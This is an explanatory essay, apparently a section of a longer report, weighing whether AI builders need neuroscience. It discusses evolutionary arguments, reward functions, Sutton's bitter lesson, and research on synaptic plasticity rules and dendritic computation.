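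Compression can also pick out features that are useful for more than one task. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network that recognises objects in photographs and used the result to initialise a second network that had to read house numbers. When it inherited only the compressed first layer, the second network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 when it received an exact copy of the original layer. Inheriting the last two layers slowed learning because they were specific to the old task. Compression therefore preserved both general and specialised knowledge, and a real genome may well contain both.

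In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested an idea closer to Bostrom's, that evolution can extend a brain by copying a part that already works. Their networks read a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 units to do this for two digits, then added identical copies one at a time to handle longer stretches, up to 40 digits.

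The connections between modules still had to differ, since copying them had failed in earlier work. The number of trained values grew in proportion to the length of the stretch when backpropagation set each of these connections directly, but hardly grew when a small "genome" network generated them. This supports the idea that a compact recipe can produce a much more capable network largely by repetition. As in the work of Shuvaev and colleagues, though, backpropagation found the recipe, not evolution.

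Zador and Bostrom are closer on the last stage of human evolution. Zador expects the step from mouse to human to be fairly small, because he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. They disagree mainly about how much inherited structure the mouse already has.

### The learning algorithm and the trained brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, says "understanding the brain" can mean two things. One is knowing the algorithm by which it learns. The other is knowing everything an adult brain computes after years of learning, and how its cells do it. He can therefore expect the first fairly soon even if he believes the second will take centuries. Similarly, programmers write the procedure that trains a language model, but nobody can explain what all the resulting weights do.

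Byrnes also thinks that engineers can often ignore how a circuit works once they know what it does. Neuroscientists have struggled to explain how a small group of neurons in crustaceans produces a steady rhythm, but a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code. This is a good answer to the complexity brake, but it is weaker for learning rules. Anyone can check whether a line of code produces a rhythm, but a simplified learning rule that works in a small network might fail in a large one.

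Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, explains Byrnes's theory in a 2025 essay for Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus (which is important for memory) and the cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly hard-wired, controls innate reflexes, and sends out the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. These signals lead squirrels to learn to bury nuts and people to learn to deceive one another, even though their cortices have largely the same structure.

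On this view, an engineer has to understand the learning algorithm and part of the steering subsystem, but not what the algorithm has learned. Byrnes suspects a machine would need curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech. He doubts it would need human social instincts, because these vary enormously between people who are all generally intelligent. He admits that he doesn't know everything it would need.

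Byrnes's division depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning it may have an inherited layout but starts with no useful content. Some of Zador's evidence seems to count against this. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and Zador takes this as a sign of innate circuitry for faces. But Byrnes can attribute the preference to the steering subsystem, which has its own simple visual system. The monkeys would behave the same way in either case, so researchers would have to find out which part of the brain is responsible to tell the two explanations apart.

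### Marblestone's case for reward functions

Bostrom mentioned an inborn drive only in passing, as one possible difference between people and dolphins. Marblestone thinks drives of this kind may be the main thing missing from AI. In his Asterisk essay, he lists three ingredients of a learning system: its architecture, learning rule and training signals. A reward function, or a similar formula, produces the training signals by scoring how well the system is doing. Marblestone says AI researchers have "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but barely explored training signals.

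In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone tells Patel that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution built many goals for different parts of the brain, and that these goals switch on at different ages, so that a child in effect follows a curriculum. Good training signals direct attention to what is worth learning, which could help explain why people learn so much from so little experience.

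His essay describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how this might work. In the model, two crude inborn cues are enough to start a system learning to tell where someone is looking, a fairly sophisticated social skill. The system starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the system can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so once the system can find hands and faces, it can learn to judge the direction of a person's gaze.

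It is harder to explain how evolution could attach rewards to ideas that did not exist when the brain evolved. Marblestone would be ashamed to make a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, but no gene can refer to scientists. Byrnes proposes that parts of the brain learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose that a small, dark, fast-moving object triggers an inborn flinch. A predictor learns which activity in the learning subsystem tends to come just before the flinch, including the activity of neurons that represent spiders. From then on, the word "spider" can set off some of the same reaction. The genome only has to supply the crude detector, the flinch and the predictor.

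A design like this could easily fit in the genome. Patel points out that a reward function may take only one line of computer code, so a thousand of them would not need much space. Marblestone also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A circuit that has to work without any learning needs many distinct cell types because its neurons must recognise one another by their molecules, while a general learning network can repeat a few types.

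The survey fits Byrnes's theory, but it doesn't show what all those cells do. The same regions control breathing, hunger and body temperature, which also need specialised circuits but have little to do with intelligence. Songbirds provide better evidence for complex reward signals. Dopamine neurons in a young bird's brain respond to how closely each note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This shows that brains can compute elaborate rewards, but it doesn't show that these rewards are what AI is missing.

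Marblestone describes the emphasis on reward functions as a "personal hunch" and says that nobody knows whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation or a different method. If it uses a much better method, the learning rule could be the missing ingredient. He wants neuroscientists to map an entire mouse brain to settle such questions.

If Marblestone's hunch is right, AI researchers don't have to wait for neuroscientists to explain how synapses change. They already have learning rules that work, and they can test new reward functions on a computer without knowing which ones the brain uses. Marblestone even allows that trial and error might be enough. He tells Patel that evolution is in some sense the simplest algorithm, and if it produced the brain, "maybe the simple algorithms can just get you anything if you do it enough".

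## The case that no neuroscience is needed

Marblestone's remark about evolution is a cautious version of an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. Evolution produced human intelligence through a search that used no knowledge of how brains work, so people running a similar search might not need that knowledge either.

### Turing's child machine

In the paper that introduced his conversation test, Turing (1950) doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass it. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to write the program by hand, even "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

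Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that something like it would therefore be easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

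Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. Evolution also relies on random mutations, while an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

The second reason requires some understanding of the machine, but not of the brain. This is compatible with Turing's remark that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, because he meant this mainly about the later stages of education. An experimenter might know the original design well enough to repair it but be unable to follow what the machine has learned. Engineers who train neural networks today are in roughly this position.

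Turing also noticed that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Suppose a child has to discover a text of 1,000 letters by guessing and hears only yes or no. If all 26 letters are equally likely at each position, each letter takes about 4.7 bits, so the child would need about 4,700 answers. Turing concluded that the teacher needs another channel, such as language. The same limit applies to an evolutionary search whose only feedback is which of two candidates did better.

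Turing still thought random search was reasonable, because very many behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. He had little evidence for this assumption, which is the opposite of Minai's premise that successful designs are rare. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he had taught his own experimental child machine only "a few things". If Zador is right about how much newborn animals inherit, the notebook comparison is also misleading, and the child machine would be harder to find, though the experimenter could still search for it.

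### The evolutionary argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the comparison with evolution to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI "before long", by which Chalmers means within centuries. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes and examines both premises.

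Shulman and Bostrom think the second premise could rest on either of two arguments. The first is that if blind evolution solved the problem, there must be workable designs that are not too hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. This argument requires a separate reason to think that engineers can match evolution, and anyone confident enough in engineers hardly needs evolution as evidence.

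The other argument is that programmers could rerun evolution on a computer. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward rerun would be out of reach even after another century of improving chips, so this argument depends on making the evolutionary search far more efficient.

Both arguments count against the claim that trial and error is hopeless without knowledge of how synapses learn, but only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

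### The objection from luck

Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Every civilisation would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe them. This is an observation selection effect. If people owe their existence to luck on that scale, a programmer who wanted to repeat evolution reliably would have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

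How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if tails. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at the room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number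 and leaves the odds even.

The second assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there should then be vastly more observers like us. It raises the odds of that view by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Some people will see that as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it.

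The Self-Sampling Assumption alone does not show whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve, because all evolved observers would find that it had evolved in either case. People who accept only this assumption need evidence that observers would not be certain to find.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved several times. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find that it also evolved in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows' ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into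 a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If complex learning required an extremely unlikely event, it probably would not have evolved repeatedly.

Shulman and Bostrom add several qualifications. An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. No other lineage has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented this by driving their closest rivals extinct. And all these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, which means they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

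The point about neurons matters most for the dispute about synapses. If the wormlike ancestor already had synapses that could learn, octopuses and crows show that evolution can readily build clever brains from such synapses, but not that it can readily discover them. Evolution might have needed luck to discover them, and how they learn is what some forecasters want neuroscience to explain. Engineers could use a substitute such as backpropagation, but octopuses would be no evidence of how well it works.

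The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require a large number of very unlikely steps. Suppose it requires n hard steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. Among the few planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is about fⁿ. Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of successful planets would finish at least as early as Earth, compared with about one in five billion with a hundred steps.

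Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably only a few hard steps, with at most one in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. This makes it unlikely that luck sped up evolution at hundreds of points. But a single step could still have been extremely improbable, and we can't tell from the timing how improbable it was. The physicist Brandon Carter, who developed this kind of reasoning, thought the late arrival of humans was a sign that intelligence rarely evolves.

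Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. Responding in *The Singularity*, Chalmers agrees that the octopus evidence carries some weight and is fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption, but he gives the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". He relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This gives little support to the view that neuroscience is unnecessary, since he expects emulation to require good simulations of cells, "their connections and their plasticity". But he denies that people must understand themselves completely before they can build AI, because artificial evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

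### Algorithms that design AI

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, turned the evolutionary argument into a research programme. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an AI-generating algorithm, which would start with little intelligence and find and combine the building blocks of intelligence itself. It would search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the networks learn. Clune contrasts this with the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the blocks one by one without knowing what they are or how many they need. In an MIT Technology Review interview that UBC Computer Science (2021) excerpted, he added that the researchers would still face the "Herculean task" of putting the blocks together.

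If such a search can find a good learning algorithm, researchers don't have to supply one from the brain or anywhere else. Generating environments determines what the machine should learn and in what order, which Turing left to the teacher. Quanta Magazine describes an early attempt called POET, which Clune, Stanley and two colleagues released in 2019. It evolves two-legged virtual robots together with obstacle courses for them to cross, and sometimes moves a robot to a different course. One robot learned to cross flat ground by dragging a knee. It then had to learn to walk upright on a course with short stumps, and was much faster when it returned to the flat course.

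Clune has also suggested using a neural network to generate any kind of environment. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a step in this direction, a Google DeepMind agent that practises in worlds generated by a network called Genie 3. A model based on Google's Gemini scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on the results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues more generally that agents cope better with unfamiliar tasks if they train on a constant supply of new, learnable challenges. SIMA 2 improved with practice, but it relied on Gemini, which Google had already trained, so it is not an example of intelligence growing from almost nothing.

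Clune argues that his approach may be the fastest path to general AI, though he accepts that the manual approach could get there first. He cites Darwinian evolution as the precedent for his approach, so his proposal is open to the same doubt about luck.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning from rewards, argues instead from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he finds that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods with built-in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge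 of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton says researchers keep building in knowledge because it always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and methods that can use increasingly cheap computation overtake the rest. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", such as search and learning, that can discover the complexity of the world.

Sutton's examples are strong evidence against writing the contents of an adult mind into a machine, but weaker evidence against neuroscience. They involve knowledge of a subject, or of how researchers believed they themselves thought, and none of them tests whether it helps to know how synapses change. A learning rule copied from the brain might be the kind of general method he recommends. Bostrom or Byrnes could accept all his examples and still want to know the rule. Chess and Go also have clear winners, which makes it easy to measure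 whether a program is improving. Anyone searching for general intelligence has to find a comparable measure.

### Understanding intelligence instead of the brain

AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once argued that engineers had to understand intelligence, but not the brain. His *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) criticises several popular plans for AI, including running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, duplicating the brain from scans, and evolving AI with enormous computing power. He thought they all appealed to people who wanted to avoid figuring out how intelligence works. He granted that duplication and evolution would eventually succeed, though evolution might take "a computer the size of the Moon".

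Like The Algorithmic Bridge, Yudkowsky compared the missing theory of intelligence to aerodynamics, but he concluded that engineers with such a theory would not need to copy the brain. He thought that without one, AI researchers were like alchemists who had no chemistry and no good reason to expect their recipes to work.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that AI researchers had not been finding powerful insights at an encouraging rate. A day earlier, in *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) had called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy". He thought a machine would also need much of what people already know. Language models later acquired much of that knowledge by training on human writing, without the theory Yudkowsky wanted.

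Other critics objected that machine learning routinely produces working programs that nobody understands. Similarly, in aviation, the Montgolfier brothers' balloons flew even though the brothers thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted them.

Yudkowsky now rejects the idea that people must understand intelligence to produce it. He and Nate Soares write that this idea "doesn't hold water" in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They attribute recent progress to gradient descent, which works without anyone understanding intelligence, and natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it either. In 2008, Yudkowsky had already accepted that blind methods could work in principle, but wrote that hopes "tend to be unjustified" without insight.

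The engineers who built these systems did, however, know exactly how gradient descent changes each weight and why the error tends to fall. People derived this learning rule with calculus, whereas evolution had to arrive at one by trial and error. Because the rule worked, the engineers needed neither a theory of intelligence nor knowledge of the brain's own learning rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares still believe that scientists can understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also from the supplement, they argue that there must be a general pattern to discover, because brains that evolved to chip handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors without a specialised region for each task. But they no longer present discovering this pattern as a condition for building powerful AI. They want to discover it because they think people need a mature science of intelligence to build a superintelligence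 without threatening human survival.

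## How synapses change in the brain, and how much of the detail matters

The learning rule behind today's neural networks can be written on one line, but neuroscientists have found nothing so simple in the brain. Over fifty years, they have measured several ways that synapses change, on timescales from milliseconds to seconds. Some of the latest experiments show that different parts of one cell follow different rules. An engineer might need all of this detail or hardly any of it.

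### Long-term potentiation

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of rapid stimulation strengthened synapses for hours in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. This effect is the long-term potentiation that Allen and Greaves mention. Experimenters later found the opposite effect, long-term depression, in which a synapse stays weaker.

At many synapses, the change starts when the sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron. Magnesium ions block their channels unless the receiving side is already electrically active, so calcium flows in only when both sides are active together. A large inflow sets off reactions that add glutamate receptors of another type and strengthen the synapse. The early phase of the change depends on signals near the synapse, and the later phase also requires the cell to make new proteins.

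A programmer can replace most of this chemistry with a few characters of code. The NMDA receptor does roughly what the product xy does in Hebb's formula, and the new proteins make the change last, which computer memory does by default. Byrnes's point about rhythm circuits seems to apply to these molecules too, but it is less clear that "both sides active together" correctly describes what they accomplish.

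### Spike timing

Hebb's wording implies that the first cell fires before the second, but the formula Δw = ηxy ignores the order. In the late 1990s, experimenters showed that the order matters at many synapses, an effect called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires.

Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The standard formula is

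Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly it shrinks as the time between spikes grows. Measured time constants are typically a few tens of milliseconds. Suppose both time constants are 20 milliseconds and both A's are 0.01. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, the weight rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.006. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, the weight falls by the same amount. With a gap of 100 milliseconds, the change is only about 0.00007.

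The formula describes pairs of spikes under controlled conditions, and the curve changes when those conditions change. In one class of cortical neuron, activating two synapses less than 5 micrometres apart widens the window for strengthening, and activating two less than 40 micrometres apart disrupts weakening. An engineer who copied the textbook curve would therefore copy only part of what a synapse does.

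### Rewards and changes that span seconds

Twenty milliseconds is too short for most of what animals learn. A mouse that presses a lever may get its water a second later, long after the spikes that caused the press. Three-factor rules, such as the reward-based version of Hebb's rule, add a third signal to the activity on the two sides of the synapse. A common version handles the delay by replacing xy with an eligibility trace, e, a temporary mark that recent activity leaves at the synapse. This gives Δw = ηer, where r is again the reward signal. If the trace fades with a time constant of one second, 37% of it remains when a reward arrives one second later.

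Dopamine is the best-known candidate for the third signal. In *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues simulated a neuron from the striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine. In their model, each synapse changes according to its own calcium level and a reward signal. That signal still reaches many synapses at once, so credit assignment remains a problem.

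Behavioural timescale plasticity, found in the hippocampus, departs further from Hebb's rule. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how it strengthens synapses onto place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The trigger is a single plateau, a sustained electrical event in the outer branches of the receiving neuron that lets in calcium. The sending and receiving neurons don't have to fire together, and the inputs can come seconds before or after the plateau.

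A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers half a metre of track in two seconds, but only half a centimetre in 20 milliseconds. With the two-second window, a single run could therefore link a place to what the mouse met on the way there. The effect is stronger on one side of the plateau than on the other, which might let the hippocampus store predictions about what comes next.

People who want AI to learn from less data have good reason to care about a rule that works in one trial. The rule would be easy to program, since it needs only two slowly fading traces and their overlap, but deciding when to trigger a plateau is harder. In the brain, strong inputs, reduced inhibition and chemical signals from elsewhere all contribute, for example when an animal explores somewhere new. Someone would have to work out what those signals select for, which is closer to Marblestone's question about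 training signals than to a question about synapses.

### Two rules in one neuron

Most models apply the same learning rule to every synapse on a neuron. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, at the University of California San Diego, tested this assumption in living mice and published the result in Science in April 2025. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that for two weeks the mice practised pressing a lever after a tone to get water, while the researchers imaged individual synapses on one type of neuron in the upper layers of the motor cortex. One sensor showed when glutamate reached a synapse and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron, so the researchers could see both a single synapse's input and the whole cell's output.

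The researchers compared two sets of dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, grew stronger if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, grew stronger if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. The strengthened synapses formed clusters on the apical dendrites but not on the basal ones.

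Such a correlation could have many causes, so the researchers stopped some of the neurons from firing. Training then no longer strengthened synapses on the basal dendrites, but those on the apical dendrites changed as before. This is strong evidence that only the basal rule depends on the neuron's output.

| Form of plasticity | What strengthens the synapse | Does the receiving neuron have to fire? |
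|---|---|---|
| Spike timing | The sender fires just before the receiver | Yes |
| Three-factor, common version | Activity on both sides, then a reward signal | Usually |
| Behavioural timescale | Input within seconds of a plateau | No, but it needs the plateau |
| Basal dendrites in the motor cortex | Input while the neuron fires | Yes |
| Apical dendrites in the motor cortex | Input together with neighbouring synapses | No |

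The finding seems to count against Bostrom's guess that the brain has two or three learning rules. One type of neuron in one brain area uses two, and the table lists others. Ignacio Morgado, a psychobiologist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that synapses strengthen in more varied and complex ways than scientists had known.

Still, the number of learning rules depends on whether one counts mechanisms or formulas. Apical dendrites may be more electrically isolated from the cell body, so the neuron's own spikes may have little effect there. If every synapse responded to the voltage and calcium around it, synapses near the cell body would change with the neuron's output, and distant ones with the activity of their neighbours. Modellers have reproduced many of the measured differences between parts of a dendrite with a single mechanism of this kind. Bostrom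 could therefore be about right on the number of mechanisms but wrong on the number of formulas. An engineer who simulates neurons as single points would still need the separate formulas.

It isn't clear how general the finding is. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, had already found that after mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it in the auditory cortex grew in the outermost apical dendrites but not in the basal ones. That supports the idea that the parts of a neuron learn separately, but in the motor cortex both sets of dendrites changed.

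UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* suggests that AI designers could use several rules within one unit, as neurons do. Perhaps they could, but the experiment didn't compare learners that use one rule with those that use two. Wright says it is still a big question why neurons use several rules at once.

### Computation inside a neuron

Dendrites may also do some of the brain's computing, apart from learning. An artificial unit, which computes a single weighted sum, cannot perform some simple tasks. For example, no choice of weights makes a unit respond to a red circle and a blue square but not to a red square or a blue circle. Let r, b, c and s be the weights for red, blue, circle and square, and let θ be the threshold. Responding to the first two requires r + c > θ and b + s > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Not responding to the other two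 requires r + s < θ and b + c < θ, so the same four weights must add up to less than 2θ.

A neuron can get around this if one branch responds strongly to red and circle together and another to blue and square together. Khodadadi and colleagues showed that their reward-based rule can teach a simulated neuron to solve a problem of this type, and that the position of the synapses on the branches affects how well it does. But a small network of ordinary units can solve it too, with one middle unit for each combination, so in this example dendrites only reduce the number of units needed.

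In October 2026, a team led by Xu Ninglong at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *Science* that dendrites take part in a more abstract task (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making*). The team trained mice to classify sounds as high or low. The boundary moved without warning, so the same sound could require opposite choices at different times. The mice could tell which boundary applied only from the rewards. Each mouse needed about two months of training, according to Zheng (2026), in *为AI发展带来新启示*.

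The researchers recorded activity in the apical dendrite and the cell body of the same neurons in the auditory cortex. The dendrite mainly carried the rule the mouse had inferred, the cell body mainly carried the sound, and both carried the choice. When they used light to activate neurons that inhibit the dendrites, the choice signal in the cell body weakened. Zheng adds that in the team's earlier experiments, which involved no rule inference, activity in the two parts of the neuron had usually matched.

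Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) concludes from this experiment that the brain slowly strengthens synapses only after it has confirmed a hypothesis several times. The experiment did not test that, because it measured activity in dendrites, not changes in synapses, and the mice had already spent two months learning that boundaries move. It does show that a real neuron can combine a rule with a sensation in a way that a simple sum cannot.

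Artificial networks can also change their behaviour without changing their weights, as some did in the T-maze experiment of 2008. So even if mice switch rules inside single neurons, a machine may do so by passing signals between simpler units. That could take many more units and more energy, and Xinhua reasonably mentions efficiency as one thing AI might learn from the brain.

Memory is a more promising place to look for a detail that engineers can't so easily replace. Artificial networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. SyNergy (2026), a research cluster in Munich, describes a simulation in which controlling plasticity in particular dendrites might let a circuit learn flexibly and keep its memories stable. The simulated circuit used sounds to tell apart images that looked alike. This is a candidate mechanism in a model, and it would still have to work better than the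 methods engineers already have to keep networks from forgetting old skills.

### Which details constrain a learner

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) proposes sorting the brain's details into those that limit which algorithms a brain can use and those that only help it run whatever algorithm it has. The paper compares this with a computer. The treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't favour one program over another, whereas limited memory rules some programs out.

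They think surprisingly few details are of the limiting kind. They emphasise two, that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing and strong connections use energy. If two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, the arrangement that uses the least energy under these limits gives each neuron one quantity, whereas without the limits each neuron could carry any mixture of the two. Single neurons in the brain often do respond to one thing. Models with only a few such limits can predict how individual neurons behave, including the regular grid of locations at which some cells fire as an animal moves around.

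Whittington and Dorrell guess, "if pushed", that plasticity rules and dendrites play a lesser role in most known cases. They suggest that the variety of learning rules helps keep learning stable. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

Whittington and Dorrell's argument is mostly about the algorithms that a trained brain runs, and only a little about how it acquired them. Two learning rules might produce the same trained network even if one needs a thousand times more experience than the other. They do count one fact about learning as a real constraint: a synapse has only local information, so it probably can't carry out exact backpropagation.

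### Searching for rules that work

Researchers could test more directly how much the detail matters by trying many plasticity rules and seeing how many work. Models are useful here because the link between plasticity and learning is less certain than plasticity itself, as *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) points out. The rules that experimenters measure at single synapses often fail to produce memory in models of whole networks.

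Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference*. Tim Vogels, a neuroscientist at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, was one of the two senior researchers. The team simulated a network of 4,096 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 1,024 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The neurons communicated by spikes, and each connected to about a tenth of the others.

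Such a network has four types of connection: excitatory to excitatory, excitatory to inhibitory, inhibitory to excitatory, and inhibitory to inhibitory. Each type had its own rule, a more flexible version of the spike-timing formula with six adjustable numbers. Two gave the change in the connection after any spike by the sender or the receiver, two gave the change for each order of firing, and two were time constants. The search therefore had 24 numbers to set.

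The researchers tested whether a set of rules kept the network's activity realistic. Neurons had to fire between 1 and 50 times a second on average, the weights had to settle, and the firing had to be irregular and not too synchronised. None of the tests measured memory. Some networks passed a test in unintended ways, such as with a few neurons firing at unrealistic rates, so the researchers measured each property in several ways.

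The researchers first drew 10,000 sets of rules at random, and none passed every test. That puts the share of working sets below roughly 0.03%. They then applied the tests in stages. They trained a separate neural network on the results to predict which settings would pass the first test, drew new candidates from those settings, added the next test, and repeated the process. By the end of the fourth round, more than half of the candidates passed every test.

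The search took about 200,000 simulations. A similar simulation takes around five minutes on one processor, according to *Multifidelity Simulation-based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators* (2025). At that speed, the search would take about two years on one processor, or less than a day on a thousand. Good sets of rules were rare, as skeptics of trial and error would expect, but partial successes helped narrow the search.

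In a second version of the search, the plasticity rules were small neural networks whose inputs could also include voltage, the synapse's current weight and the activity of neighbouring synapses. Across the project, Confavreux and colleagues found thousands of different combinations of rules that worked. The rules often gave contradictory predictions for the standard laboratory experiment with pairs of spikes, so they were not all small variations on one rule.

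*Memory by a thousand rules*, from the same line of research, again describes thousands of sets of four rules, chosen only because they kept a network stable. Nearly all of them also gave the network a simple memory, in that it responded differently to new and familiar stimuli. Confavreux (2025), in *Memory as a byproduct of stability through hysteresis*, connects this with hysteresis, meaning that a system's present state depends on its past. Further searches found rules for more complex effects seen in animals, such as replay, in which a network repeats earlier patterns of activity.

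Evolutionary search can find such rules too. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025) repeatedly presented one stimulus to a network and rewarded rules that made it respond more strongly to that stimulus than to a new one. When only the connections between excitatory neurons could change, the search found a rule much like the classical spike-timing rule. When only the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons could change, it found a rule that didn't closely resemble any experimenters had reported. Both rules produced the stronger response to the familiar stimulus, which a network without plasticity could not do.

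If many rules produce the same memory, an engineer who wants that memory doesn't need to know which one the brain uses, and neuroscientists may have trouble finding out. Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) showed in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* that quite different rules can account for the same recordings, so recording a network's activity may never be enough to identify its rule. Huehne (2025) notes in *Systematic analysis of meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules reveals degeneracy and fragility* that plasticity rules differ widely across species and brain regions but often produce similar circuits.

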